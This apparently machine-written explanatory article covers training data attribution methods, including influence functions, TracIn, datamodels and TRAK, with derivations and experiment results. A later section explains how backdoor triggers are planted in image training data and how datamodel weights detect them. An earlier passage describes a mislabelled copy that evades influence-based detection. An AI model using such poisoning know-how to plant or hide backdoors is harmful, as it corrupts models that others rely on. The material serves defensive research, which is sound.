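# Datamodels and TRAK: predicting how training data changes a model's outputs

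## What attribution scores should predict, and how influence functions and TracIn compute them

Data attribution traces a machine-learning model's output back to the examples the model learned from. An attribution method takes one output, such as an image classifier's prediction for a photograph, and gives each training example a score for its effect on that output. Researchers use these scores to explain predictions, find mislabelled data, detect examples that an attacker has planted, and put a value on data. Datamodels (2022) and TRAK (2023) are attribution methods from the same group at MIT. Older alternatives include influence functions, which machine-learning researchers borrowed from statistics, and TracIn, which came from Google.

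### The retraining question

Attribution scores are hard to judge without agreement on what they should predict. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) start by asking what a model would output on a given input if it had been trained on a different subset of the data. Scores that measure how much each training example matters to an output should predict how that output changes when some of those examples are removed from the training set.

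The training set consists of n examples z₁, …, zₙ, each an input with its label. The model's parameters, θ, are the numbers adjusted during training. The loss L(zᵢ, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on example zᵢ, and the goal of training is to find the parameters θ* that minimize the average loss over the training set. The gradient ∇L(zᵢ, θ) is a vector with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it describes how the loss curves around θ*.

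The target example z is the input whose output needs explaining, and it can come from the test set or the training set. The model output function f(z, θ) gives the single number to track for z. This number can be the loss on z, but for classifiers Ilyas and colleagues use the correct-class margin, which is the model's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any wrong class. Recording only whether the prediction was right would discard the model's confidence and would suit a linear predictor badly.

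Neural network training usually starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data give different models. Ilyas and colleagues therefore treat the output as a random quantity and ask about the whole range of models that a training procedure can produce from a given subset.

### Influence functions

Retraining a model on a subset of its training data is a slow way to find out how that subset affects its outputs. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought a faster method from 1970s statistics into modern machine learning. Influence functions estimate the effect of changing a training example's weight very slightly instead of deleting the example.

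Suppose example i gets a little extra weight ε, so that the new parameters θ(ε) minimise

(1/n) Σⱼ L(zⱼ, θ) + ε L(zᵢ, θ).

At a minimum the gradient is zero:

(1/n) Σⱼ ∇L(zⱼ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(zᵢ, θ*) = 0. The parameters therefore move at the rate

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ*),

and by the chain rule the output on the target moves at the rate

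IF(z, zᵢ) = −∇f(z, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ*).

This last quantity is the influence function score. A positive score means that extra weight on example i raises the output. Deleting the example corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted effect of deletion is −1/n times the score.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) describes the score as the effect of extra weight but omits the minus sign from the formula, which reverses the sign of every score.

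The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training set, which Koh and Liang describe as the resistance of the other examples. If the gradient of example i points in a direction where the average loss is nearly flat, the parameters can move far before the loss on the other examples rises much, so the influence is large. Koh and Liang illustrated the role of H⁻¹ with a logistic regression model that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹, the formula classed every training image with the target's label as helpful and every image with the other label as harmful, but many of the harmful images actually shared the target's label.

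For a model with p parameters, H has p² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations, too many for a network with millions of parameters. Koh and Liang instead approximate the product of H⁻¹ and the target's gradient with iterative methods that never form the matrix. They do this once per target, and each training example then requires one gradient and one dot product. On logistic regression with ten digit classes, the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes when they deleted an example and retrained.

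### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian by watching the target's loss during training. When stochastic gradient descent uses example i at step t, it moves the parameters by −ηₜ ∇L(zᵢ, θₜ), where ηₜ is the learning rate. To first order, the target's loss then falls by ηₜ ∇L(zᵢ, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ). Adding up these amounts over every step that used example i gives that example's share of the total fall in loss. Replaying every step is impractical, so the usable version sums over checkpoints, copies of the parameters that engineers save at intervals during training:

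TracIn(z, zᵢ) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(zᵢ, θₖ) · ∇L(z, θₖ).

A positive TracIn score means that the training example lowered the target's loss. If the output f is the negative of the loss, the influence function score is ∇L(z, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ*). TracIn instead sums over checkpoints and omits the inverse Hessian.

Because of this omission, TracIn needs no matrix inversion and does not assume that training reached a minimum, but it also does not correct for the other training examples. In the model of 1s and 7s, pixel values are never negative, so the gradients of two images with the same label have a non-negative dot product at every checkpoint. TracIn therefore could not identify a harmful image that shared the target's label. The choice of checkpoints also matters. Garima and colleagues found that late checkpoints add little, because gradients are tiny once the loss has flattened. *Understanding AI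 from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

TracIn also differs in aim, because it divides up the change in loss over one actual training run rather than predicting what retraining would do. Garima and colleagues see this as a strength. If a dataset contains two near-identical images, deleting one may change nothing even though the pair matters a great deal, so a method that estimates the effect of single deletions will miss both.

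### Why influence functions fail in deep networks

The derivation assumed that the loss is strictly convex, with a single minimum and an invertible Hessian there, and that training reached that minimum. Using the formula in practice also requires a good approximation of H⁻¹. Deep networks cause problems with all three. Their loss has many minima, and engineers usually stop training before reaching one. At the stopping point, H can be singular or have negative eigenvalues, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) treats the classical formula as undefined in that case. The usual fix, which *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) also adopts, replaces H with G + λI. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses, and λ is a small positive damping term that makes the sum invertible.

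The resulting loss of accuracy depends on the network. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, first trained networks small enough for an exact Hessian on the Iris dataset of flower measurements. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the influence estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the effects of actual retraining. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular and needed damping, and the correlation fell to 0.508. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, which Basu and colleagues link partly to the sharper curvature of deeper networks, which makes a first-order approximation less reliable. Approximating the inverse Hessian added little error on Iris, but the error grew with depth.

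Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, took the mismatch apart. Their comparison was with leave-one-out retraining, in which the experimenter deletes one example and trains again. They found that most of the gap came from three sources:

- Retraining starts again from the initial parameters, whereas an influence function looks only at the neighbourhood of the trained ones.
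- Damping holds the estimate close to the trained parameters.
- If the original training stopped early, further training changes the model whether or not anyone deletes an example.

The first-order approximation and the inexact solver contributed much less. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions estimate the effect of raising the loss on the deleted example while keeping the model's parameters, and its predictions on the training data, near their current values. This differs from the effect of retraining without the example. For a small fully connected network on handwritten digits, influence estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the first effect and 0.01 with the effect of retraining from the start. For ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, the correlations were 0.76 and −0.06. This is a fair defence of using influence functions to find mislabelled examples, but not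 to predict what retraining would do.

Some of the poor agreement between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining may come from noise in the retraining. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that leave-one-out retraining is noisy but still valid. Removing one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution of trained models very slightly, so it takes many runs to detect the shift above the noise. They also give influence functions a justification that does not require a convex loss. It starts from unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example's weight through every step of training. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out that this method therefore does not depend on convergence. If training settles into a local minimum quickly enough, the unrolled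 derivative approaches the influence function formula, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. On a small regression task, the correlation between the two reached about 0.9 late in training.

Noise cannot be the whole explanation, though. The Iris experiments had little randomness because they used the full dataset at every training step and restarted from the trained parameters, but the estimates still got worse without weight decay.

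### Underestimation in logistic regression

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested influence functions on logistic regression, where the estimates should be reliable because the loss is convex and training can reach its minimum. They removed groups of 0.25% to 25% of the training data and predicted each group's effect by adding up individual influences. The predictions ranked the groups nearly correctly, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.99, but were usually too small.

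Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, trace the shortfall to the Hessian. The influence formula holds H fixed, yet removing an example also removes that example's contribution to the curvature. The difference is negligible when examples far outnumber parameters. It is large when the two numbers are comparable or when parameters are in the majority. Rubinstein and Hopkins recompute the Hessian without example i and take a single Newton step, a jump to the minimum of the local quadratic approximation. In logistic regression this amounts to multiplying the ordinary estimate by 1/(1 − hᵢ), where

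hᵢ = ŷᵢ(1 − ŷᵢ) xᵢᵀ H⁻¹ xᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the example's feature vector, ŷᵢ is the model's predicted probability, and H is the Hessian of the summed loss, not the average. The example's leverage, hᵢ, lies between 0 and 1. At hᵢ = 0.5, the ordinary influence function gives half the corrected effect.

Across five image, email and audio datasets, the rescaled estimates stayed close to the results of retraining, while the ordinary estimates were typically too small. The correction also explains why the 2019 rankings were good. If all examples have similar leverage, every ordinary estimate is too small by a similar factor, which keeps the order the same. But on a task of telling cats from dogs, ordinary influence functions ranked the removed groups wrongly.

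An attacker could exploit this weakness. Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the training set to flip the model's prediction on that image. Ordinary influence functions tended to underestimate the effect of removing the copy, so a defender searching for examples with unusually large influence could miss it. The rescaled version came much closer to the true effect. Rubinstein and Hopkins measured the accuracy of these estimates but did not run a complete detection system, and they do not expect their method to be a secure general defence. They tested it only on logistic regression, and it still needs an inverse Hessian.

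### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues turned the retraining question into a measure that applies to any attribution method, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For a target example z, let τᵢ be the score that the method gives to training example i. The experimenter draws m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training set, each containing the same fraction α of the examples. For each subset the method's prediction is the sum of the scores of the examples in it:

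g(Sⱼ) = Σ τᵢ, over all i in Sⱼ.

The experimenter then trains a model on each subset and records its actual output on the target, f(z, θ*(Sⱼ)). The LDS for that target is the Spearman rank correlation, across the m subsets, between the predictions and the actual outputs. The method's LDS is the average over all targets.

Take four training examples with scores 0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, and four subsets of two examples each.

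| Subset | Prediction | Rank | Output after retraining | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| {1, 3} | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| {2, 4} | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 2 | 1.4 | 3 |
| {3, 4} | −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1 | 4 | 0.6 | 4 |

The ranks differ by one for {1, 3} and for {2, 4}, so the squared differences add up to 2. Spearman's formula gives 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × (4² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

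The predictions here are much smaller than the outputs, but this doesn't lower the LDS, which depends only on their order. For the same reason, an influence function can underestimate every effect by the same factor without lowering its LDS, though underestimating some examples' effects more than others can lower it. Reversing the sign of every score would change an LDS of 0.8 to −0.8, so the missing minus sign matters.

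Park and colleagues considered simpler tests. One is to check whether the top-ranked training examples resemble the target, but this is subjective, and two images can look alike without one much affecting how the model treats the other. Another is to use the scores for a practical task, such as finding mislabelled examples. Garima and colleagues tested this by planting wrong labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. TracIn placed more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the top fifth of its ranking, while influence functions, which they had restricted to the network's last layer, placed less than half there. Such results depend heavily on the task, and they don't show whether the scores predict the effects of retraining.

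Leave-one-out retraining shows what happens when a model is retrained without an example, but it needs a new model for every deleted example, and noise easily hides the effect of a single deletion. Basu and colleagues found even the retrained results unreliable on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Retraining on random subsets changes far more of the data at once, and the same retrained models can be used for every target. It also addresses the duplicates that worried Garima and colleagues, because a random half of a large dataset leaves out both copies of an image about a quarter of the time.

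Mlodozeniec and colleagues interpret the LDS as a test of how well a method ranks subsets by their effect on the average output over training runs. In a toy regression problem, they found a training point whose removal changed the average only modestly but made the outputs vary far more from run to run. Identifying such a point does not raise a method's LDS. To predict the average, datamodels use a direct but compute-intensive approach suggested by the definition, which is to retrain on many random subsets and fit the scores to the results.

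## Datamodels: fitting a linear predictor to thousands of retrained models

A datamodel is a function that predicts a retrained model's output on one target, given only a list of which training examples the model learned from, not their content. Ilyas and colleagues fit this function by ordinary supervised learning, where each data point is a training subset and its label is the output of a model trained on that subset. The preprint of their paper is titled *Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data*, and the version in the proceedings of ICML, a machine-learning conference, is titled *Datamodels: Understanding Predictions with Data and Data with Predictions*.

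### Fitting the predictor

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a fraction α and draw m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ, each containing αn of the n training examples.
2. Train a new model on each subset.
3. Record every model's margin on every target.
4. For each target, fit a linear predictor of the margin.

Subset Sⱼ enters the regression as a vector uⱼ of n zeros and ones, with a 1 for each example in the subset. If yⱼ is the target's margin under the model trained on Sⱼ, the fit minimises

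(1/m) Σⱼ (b + wᵀuⱼ − yⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

over the weights w and the constant b. The weight wᵢ is the attribution score of example i. The last term is an ℓ1 penalty, which sets small weights to exactly zero, and λ controls its strength. If the target is itself a training example, the regression uses only the subsets that leave it out.

The margin works better than a record of right and wrong answers because every model or no model classified more than 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, which leaves a regression no variation to fit for those images. Least squares also suits outputs whose noise is roughly normal, so Ilyas and colleagues trained 200 models on one fixed subset and tested whether each image's outputs followed a normal distribution. The margins were consistent with a normal distribution, but correctness, the probability of the correct class and the cross-entropy loss failed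 the test for almost every image.

The penalty reflects an expectation that any one prediction depends on few training examples. It also prevents overfitting, which is a serious risk with 50,000 weights per target. Without the penalty, a datamodel fitted to 300,000 models made worse predictions for new subsets than one fitted to only 10,000 models with a well-chosen λ. Ilyas and colleagues chose λ separately for each target, using models held out of the fit.

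Training the models takes by far the most compute, but the same pool of models works for every target. Each model can run on all the test images, and the regressions differ only in the margins they predict. For CIFAR-10, one pool gave 10,000 datamodels for test images and 50,000 for training images.

In 2022, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 ResNet-9 networks, which are small image models, on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5. They also trained 150,000 ResNet-18 networks on Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a set of satellite images labelled by land use. Each CIFAR-10 model took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight processors needed about a week to train all 300,000. Including the other values of α, they trained about four million networks. TRAK is a later attempt to approximate the result with far fewer.

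### Predicting the outputs of retrained models

On new random subsets of CIFAR-10, the predicted and actual margins had a correlation above 0.99. To get the actual margins, Ilyas and colleagues trained 100 models on each subset and averaged their outputs, which removed most of the noise from retraining.

This correlation pools all the targets together, so it is much easier to score highly on than the LDS. Suppose one image has a margin near 8 whatever the training subset, and another has a margin near 1. A predictor that always gave 8 for the first and 1 for the second would have an almost perfect pooled correlation, yet it could not rank two subsets for either image. The LDS compares subsets only within each target, so differences between easy and hard images do not raise it. In a separate experiment with 100,000 models, Ilyas and colleagues computed the rank correlation for each target,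 and it averaged only 0.32. That figure is not directly comparable with the pooled correlation, since the experiment used fewer models and the paper does not mention any averaging of outputs. Ilyas and colleagues also show three randomly chosen images for which the predictions track the actual margins within each image.

### Removing chosen examples

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether datamodels can predict the effect of removing particular training images, which tests on random subsets do not show. They used 300 CIFAR-10 test images and 100 from FMoW as targets, and removed between 10 and 1,280 training images for each. They chose which images to remove by highest or lowest datamodel weight, by influence function or TracIn score, or by similarity to the target in a trained network's representations. The predicted effect was the sum of the removed images' weights, and they measured the actual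 effect by averaging repeated retraining runs. The predicted and actual effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 for CIFAR-10 and 0.94 for FMoW.

These figures also pool over targets and over removals of very different sizes, which again makes a high correlation easier to reach. The result is still impressive because the datamodels were fitted using subsets missing a quarter or half of the data, so predicting outputs for nearly complete training sets required extrapolation. Removing up to 2,560 images with zero weight also barely changed the margin, as the datamodels predicted, and pooling cannot explain that result. The predictions were somewhat less accurate when the removals reached 20% of the training set, and when Ilyas and colleagues retrained with ResNet-18 instead of ResNet-9.

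The same weights can help find brittle predictions, which depend on a small number of training images. For each target, Ilyas and colleagues removed the 10 images with the highest weights, then 20, then 40 and so on, training 20 models each time. They then interpolated to estimate how many removals would bring the average margin below zero. Only 67% of the targets were misclassified after that many removals, so they increased the number of removals by 20%, which raised the share to 92%.

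Removing about 200 training images chosen for each target flipped about half of the CIFAR-10 predictions. The paper's introduction gives fewer than 200 images and its results section gives 250 or fewer, but both equate the number with 0.4% of the training set, which is 200. A fifth of the predictions flipped after fewer than 40 removals. Mislabelling the chosen images was more effective than removing them, and 35 mislabelled images were enough to flip half of the predictions. These numbers are upper bounds, because a better search might find smaller sets.

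The best of the older methods needed more than 600 removals to flip a fifth of the predictions. However, the comparison applied influence functions only to the network's last layer, so it does not show how well they would have done on the whole network.

### Datamodel weights and empirical influence

A simpler way to use the same pool of models is to take the average output of those trained on example i and subtract the average output of those trained without it. This difference is the example's empirical influence, which Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang used in 2020 to study how networks memorize images. Ilyas and colleagues prove that least-squares weights are proportional to empirical influence when α = 0.5, there is no penalty, and the number of subsets is unlimited. This is because the other examples are almost equally likely to be present whether or not example i is, so their effects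 cancel.

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, extend this to any α, assuming that each example enters a subset independently with probability α. The best linear weight for example i is then exactly its average influence Iᵢ, the mean change in output from adding it to a random subset. With the ℓ1 penalty, the weight becomes

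wᵢ = sign(Iᵢ) · max(|Iᵢ| − λ/(2α(1 − α)), 0).

The penalty thus shrinks every influence by the same amount and sets those below the threshold to zero.

With a limited number of models, the two approaches perform very differently. Ilyas and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time and measured the rank correlation on new subsets, averaged over the CIFAR-10 test images:

| Estimator | Output | Models | Average rank correlation |
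|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | Correctness | 25,000 | 0.028 |
| Difference of averages | Correctness | 100,000 | 0.053 |
| Difference of averages | Margin | 100,000 | 0.213 |
| Regression with ℓ1 penalty | Margin | 100,000 | 0.320 |

Switching from correctness to margin made the largest difference. The penalized regression also helped, probably because each prediction sums tens of thousands of weights, and small errors in the unimportant ones accumulate unless the penalty removes them.

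### How the subset size changes the weights

Because a weight is an average over random subsets, it depends on α, the fraction of the training set in each subset. For example, a target's margin might rise by 1 if the training set contains at least one of two identical images. Each image makes a difference only when the other is absent, so its weight is 1 − α. At α = 0.9, each weight is 0.1 and the two add up to 0.2, but removing both images actually lowers the margin by 1. The weights add up to 1 at α = 0.5 and to 1.8 at α = 0.1. No α below 1 gives the true effect of deleting just one image, which is zero.

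Ilyas and colleagues describe the same trade-off for larger groups. A photograph of a plane against a blue sky may have hundreds of similar images in the training set. A large random subset always contains enough of them, so the margin hardly varies and the regression gives each image almost no weight. Smaller subsets sometimes lack most of the group, and the regression can then divide the group's effect among its members. An unusual photograph that depends on two or three training images needs larger subsets. In small subsets, those few images are usually missing along with many others, which makes their effect hard to isolate by regression.

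*Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data* tests this account in a simulation where a linear regression model was trained on examples whose features varied in frequency. Datamodels with a high α best predicted the effect of removing all the examples that shared a rare feature, and those with a low α did best for common features. On CIFAR-10, datamodels at α = 0.1 and α = 0.5 sometimes gave their highest weights to different images for the same target.

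Models trained at a low α are also weaker. CIFAR-10 accuracy was 93% with the full training set, 90% with half of it and 72% with a tenth. A datamodel fit at α = 0.1 therefore measures influence on a much less accurate classifier than an engineer would deploy.

### Detecting backdoored training data

In a backdoor attack, someone adds a pattern called a trigger, such as a small red square, to some training images and makes sure they all have the same label. The trained model behaves normally until the attacker puts the trigger on a new image, which the model then assigns to the attacker's class. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no defence can find the altered training images without assuming something about the data or the attack, because a trigger may look just like an ordinary feature. They pasted hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet, and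 adding a hat to other images then pushed the model towards the answer "cat". A tennis ball works as a trigger for the class "tennis ball" even when the training set is unaltered.

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature's strength is how much the average margin on examples with that feature rises when the training subset gains one more such example. Datamodel weights can be used to estimate this for any group of training images. To compute the estimate, one takes each image in the group as a target, subtracts the average weight of the training images outside the group from the average weight of those inside it, and averages the differences over the targets.

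Finding the planted images then means finding the group with the greatest strength. Because the number of planted images is unknown, Khaddaj and colleagues try ten group sizes from 10 to 5,120. An exact search is intractable, so for each size they start from 1,000 random groups and swap images in and out as long as the strength improves. Images that often end up in the final groups get high scores. The defender deletes the 10% of images with the highest scores and retrains the model.

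They tested the method on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 ResNet-9 models for each. Before the defence, accuracy on images with the trigger ranged from 11% to 76%. Afterwards it was between 83% and 85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Another defence, inverse self-paced learning, gave slightly higher accuracy on images with the trigger in six of the attacks, but in one of the other two the trigger still worked 26% of the time, compared with 3% for the datamodel method.

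The assumption failed in one experiment, where the attacker had planted the trigger in 5% of the training images. At α = 0.5, every random subset contained so many planted images that one more made no difference, and the measured strength was close to zero. Even when Khaddaj and colleagues used the true group of planted images, the estimated strengths separated planted from clean images with a score of only 60.9, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Reducing α to 0.3 raised the score to 99.3. This is the same problem as with the plane against the blue sky. A defender does not know how many images the attacker planted, and so cannot tell in advance which α will reveal them.

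### When effects do not add up

A linear datamodel gives each example the same effect whatever else is in the training set. Ilyas and colleagues had little explanation for why such a simple model works so well for deep networks. Saunshi and colleagues show that the error of the best linear predictor comes entirely from interactions, which are effects that depend on a combination of two or more examples. For the two identical images at α = 0.5, the linear predictor explains two-thirds of the variance in the output, and the images' redundancy accounts for the rest.

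They also suggest why interactions might be small. If randomly redrawing many of the choices about which examples to include changes an output little, a mathematical bound limits how much interactions can contribute to it. In their experiments, many test images met this condition, but those near the decision boundary, with margins close to zero, did not. The bound is weaker evidence than it looks because it measures the error against the total size of the output, including its constant part. An image with a large average margin can therefore satisfy it even if the variation around that average is far from linear.

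Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, tested linearity on tasks where they expected it to fail. Their datamodels work with groups of training examples, and let zⱼ be 1 if group j is present and 0 otherwise. The simplest version predicts the output as a sum of R products:

Σᵣ Πⱼ (aᵣⱼ + bᵣⱼ zⱼ).

A single product can represent an answer that requires all d groups. A polynomial limited to pairs of groups could not represent it, and a full polynomial would need 2ᵈ coefficients, while the product form has only 2dR parameters. A second version, the tensor train, links the groups in a chain of small matrices.

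In the main experiment, small transformers learned to chain three arithmetic steps, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. Several of the 24 training groups taught the same step, which made them redundant, and a correct answer needed groups that taught different steps. With 1,024 retrained models, the linear datamodel had a normalized squared error of 0.669 on new subsets, compared with 0.071 for the tensor train. The linear datamodel's error was only slightly higher with 512 models, at 0.687, so most of the error came from the linear form rather than a shortage of data.

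The advantage was smaller on tasks closer to ordinary practice. When Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on facts about sport and music, the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance on new subsets and a single tensor model explained 67%. On news classification the results were mixed, and simpler nonlinear predictors did better over the full range of sample sizes. The controlled experiments used 8, 12 or 24 groups, whereas the 2022 datamodels assigned a weight to each of 50,000 images. The experiments show that additivity can fail badly when a task needs particular combinations of data, but not how often this happens in large training sets or whether tensor models could be fitted at that scale.

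### Avoiding retraining on every subset

Training thousands of large language models on different subsets is infeasible. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) keeps the regression but replaces the retrained models with small corrections to a single frozen model. For each subset, it learns a correction that takes the model's internal activations as input and adjusts its predictions. Training rewards a correction for improving predictions on the examples in its subset and penalizes it for changing predictions on other examples. A further penalty encourages the effects of the corrections to add up across examples.

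To explain a target, STRIDE applies each correction one at a time and records how far the target's loss falls. It then uses an ℓ1-penalized regression to recover the scores of individual examples, much as in a datamodel. The largest setting had 1,000 subsets and about 11.4 million training examples, so the regression has a unique answer only if very few examples matter. Dagli and colleagues calculate that if about 50 examples matter, around 617 subsets should suffice, ignoring a constant factor.

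On language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, STRIDE reached an LDS between 0.16 and 0.18, the highest of the methods compared but still low in absolute terms. The largest run took about 10 hours on one graphics processor. Dagli and colleagues describe the corrections as fitted to the results of actual retraining, but their training procedure uses no retrained models, so the link to retraining is an assumption that only the LDS tests. STRIDE also cannot show whether the effects of training data add up, because it trains the corrections to behave as if they do.

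## TRAK: attribution from randomly projected gradients

TRAK, short for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel, uses between a few and about a hundred trained models to approximate what datamodels estimate from thousands. Park and colleagues replace each trained network with a logistic regression whose inputs are the network's gradients. Since 1981, statisticians have had a formula for the effect of deleting one example from a logistic regression, and it takes little computation. TRAK applies this formula to each regression and averages the results over the networks.

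### Turning a network into a logistic regression

In logistic regression the loss on an example is log(1 + exp(−f)), where f is a linear score in favour of the correct one of two classes. A network that chooses among many classes usually has the loss −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct class. Park and colleagues track the log-odds of the correct class:

f = log(p/(1 − p)).

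This is close to the margin used for datamodels. Because exp(−f) = (1 − p)/p, the sum 1 + exp(−f) equals 1/p, so the network's loss, −log p, equals log(1 + exp(−f)). Training on any number of classes therefore minimises a two-class logistic loss, with the classes "correct" and "incorrect". The alternative, splitting c classes into c² binary problems, would require a million of them for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

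The loss now has the right form, but f is not yet linear in the parameters. The first of TRAK's five steps replaces it with a first-order approximation around the final parameters θ*:

f(z, θ) ≈ f(z, θ*) + ∇f(z, θ*)ᵀ(θ − θ*).

The gradient gᵢ = ∇f(zᵢ, θ*) is now a fixed vector of input features for example i. The terms without θ form a constant bᵢ, and training becomes a logistic regression that minimises Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−(gᵢᵀθ + bᵢ))), with one feature for each of the network's d parameters.

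A kernel is a function that measures how similar two examples are. The after kernel uses the dot product gᵢᵀgⱼ of their gradients at the end of training. The name comes from Philip Long's *Properties of the After Kernel* (2021), which contrasts it with the neural tangent kernel, the same dot product at the start of training. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that fitting the after kernel to a network's own training data gives almost the same accuracy as the network.

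That result supports the linear approximation for a fixed training set, but attribution involves predicting what happens when the training set changes. In the 2022 experiments, the after kernel also kept improving as the dataset grew, so a network retrained on half the data would have different gradients, whereas the linear model keeps them fixed. Park and colleagues acknowledge that TRAK leaves out the early phase of training, when a network's features change quickly.

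### Projection, deletion and averaging

The second step shortens the gradients. Park and colleagues draw a random d × k matrix P with independent standard normal entries and replace each gradient gᵢ with φᵢ = Pᵀgᵢ. They used k = 4,000 for their smallest image task and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the short vectors roughly preserve the dot products of the long ones, apart from a common scale that cancels in the next step. Park and colleagues justify the projection by noting that, if gradients stay fixed, gradient descent changes the outputs at rates that depend on the gradients only through their dot products.

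For a model with 300 million parameters and k = 1,024, P would fill more than a terabyte. The TRAK software therefore generates the entries of P as needed and never stores the matrix.

The third step estimates the effect of deleting example i. Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the projected training gradients. Starting from the trained parameters, the formula takes one Newton step towards the minimum of the loss without example i. The output with the example minus the output without it is then approximately

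φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀRΦ)⁻¹φᵢ (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ).

R is a diagonal matrix with entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and hᵢ is the example's leverage, which Rubinstein and Hopkins later used to rescale influence functions. The factor 1 − pᵢ comes from the slope of the loss, which is small for examples that the model already predicts confidently. Park and colleagues drop R and the leverage because neither improved the results, leaving

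τᵢ = φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ (1 − pᵢ).

Take three training examples and a target whose projected gradient is (1, 1):

| Example | Projected gradient | p | Dot product × (1 − p) | TRAK score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Here ΦᵀΦ has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its inverse halves the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. Examples 1 and 2 have the same gradient, so if one is missing, the other still pushes the model in that direction. Each therefore gets half the score its dot product alone would give it. Example 3 has no substitute and keeps its full score, twice that of example 1, although their dot products with the target are equal.

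In the fourth step, Park and colleagues repeat the calculation for M models, each trained on a different random subset of the data and given its own projection matrix. Mainly for numerical stability, they average 1 − pᵢ and φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ separately over the models, then multiply the two averages.

Averaging reduces the noise from retraining, and training on random subsets brings the estimate closer to a datamodel weight, which is also an average over random subsets. The deletion formula strictly applies only to examples that a model trained on, but scoring the whole training set with every model worked slightly better.

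The last step is soft-thresholding, which shrinks the scores and sets small ones to zero, as the ℓ1 penalty does in a datamodel. It helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on two tasks with only two classes, CIFAR-2 (the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10) and QNLI (a language model judges whether a sentence answers a question). For ImageNet, where each class has about 1,300 training images, Park and colleagues kept 1,000 non-zero scores per target.

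The same steps work for other losses that are convex in f, with the slope of the loss replacing 1 − pᵢ. For language models trained to fill in masked words, f is the sum of the log-odds of the correct tokens. For CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, f is the log-odds of picking the right caption for the image plus the log-odds of picking the right image for the caption. The choice of f matters because the method linearizes f but not the loss. Using the loss as f works badly because the loss is a strongly curved function of the log-odds.

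### Which parts matter

Park and colleagues changed one part of the estimator at a time on CIFAR-2, with k = 2,000 and no soft-thresholding:

| Version | LDS |
|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.499 |
| With the leverage term restored | 0.499 |
| With R and the leverage term restored | 0.430 |
| With R alone restored | 0.403 |
| Averaging whole scores instead of the two factors | 0.416 |
| Without the loss term 1 − p | 0.391 |
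| Without the inverse matrix | 0.056 |

Removing the inverse matrix leaves loss-weighted dot products, much like TracIn's, and almost all of the accuracy disappears.

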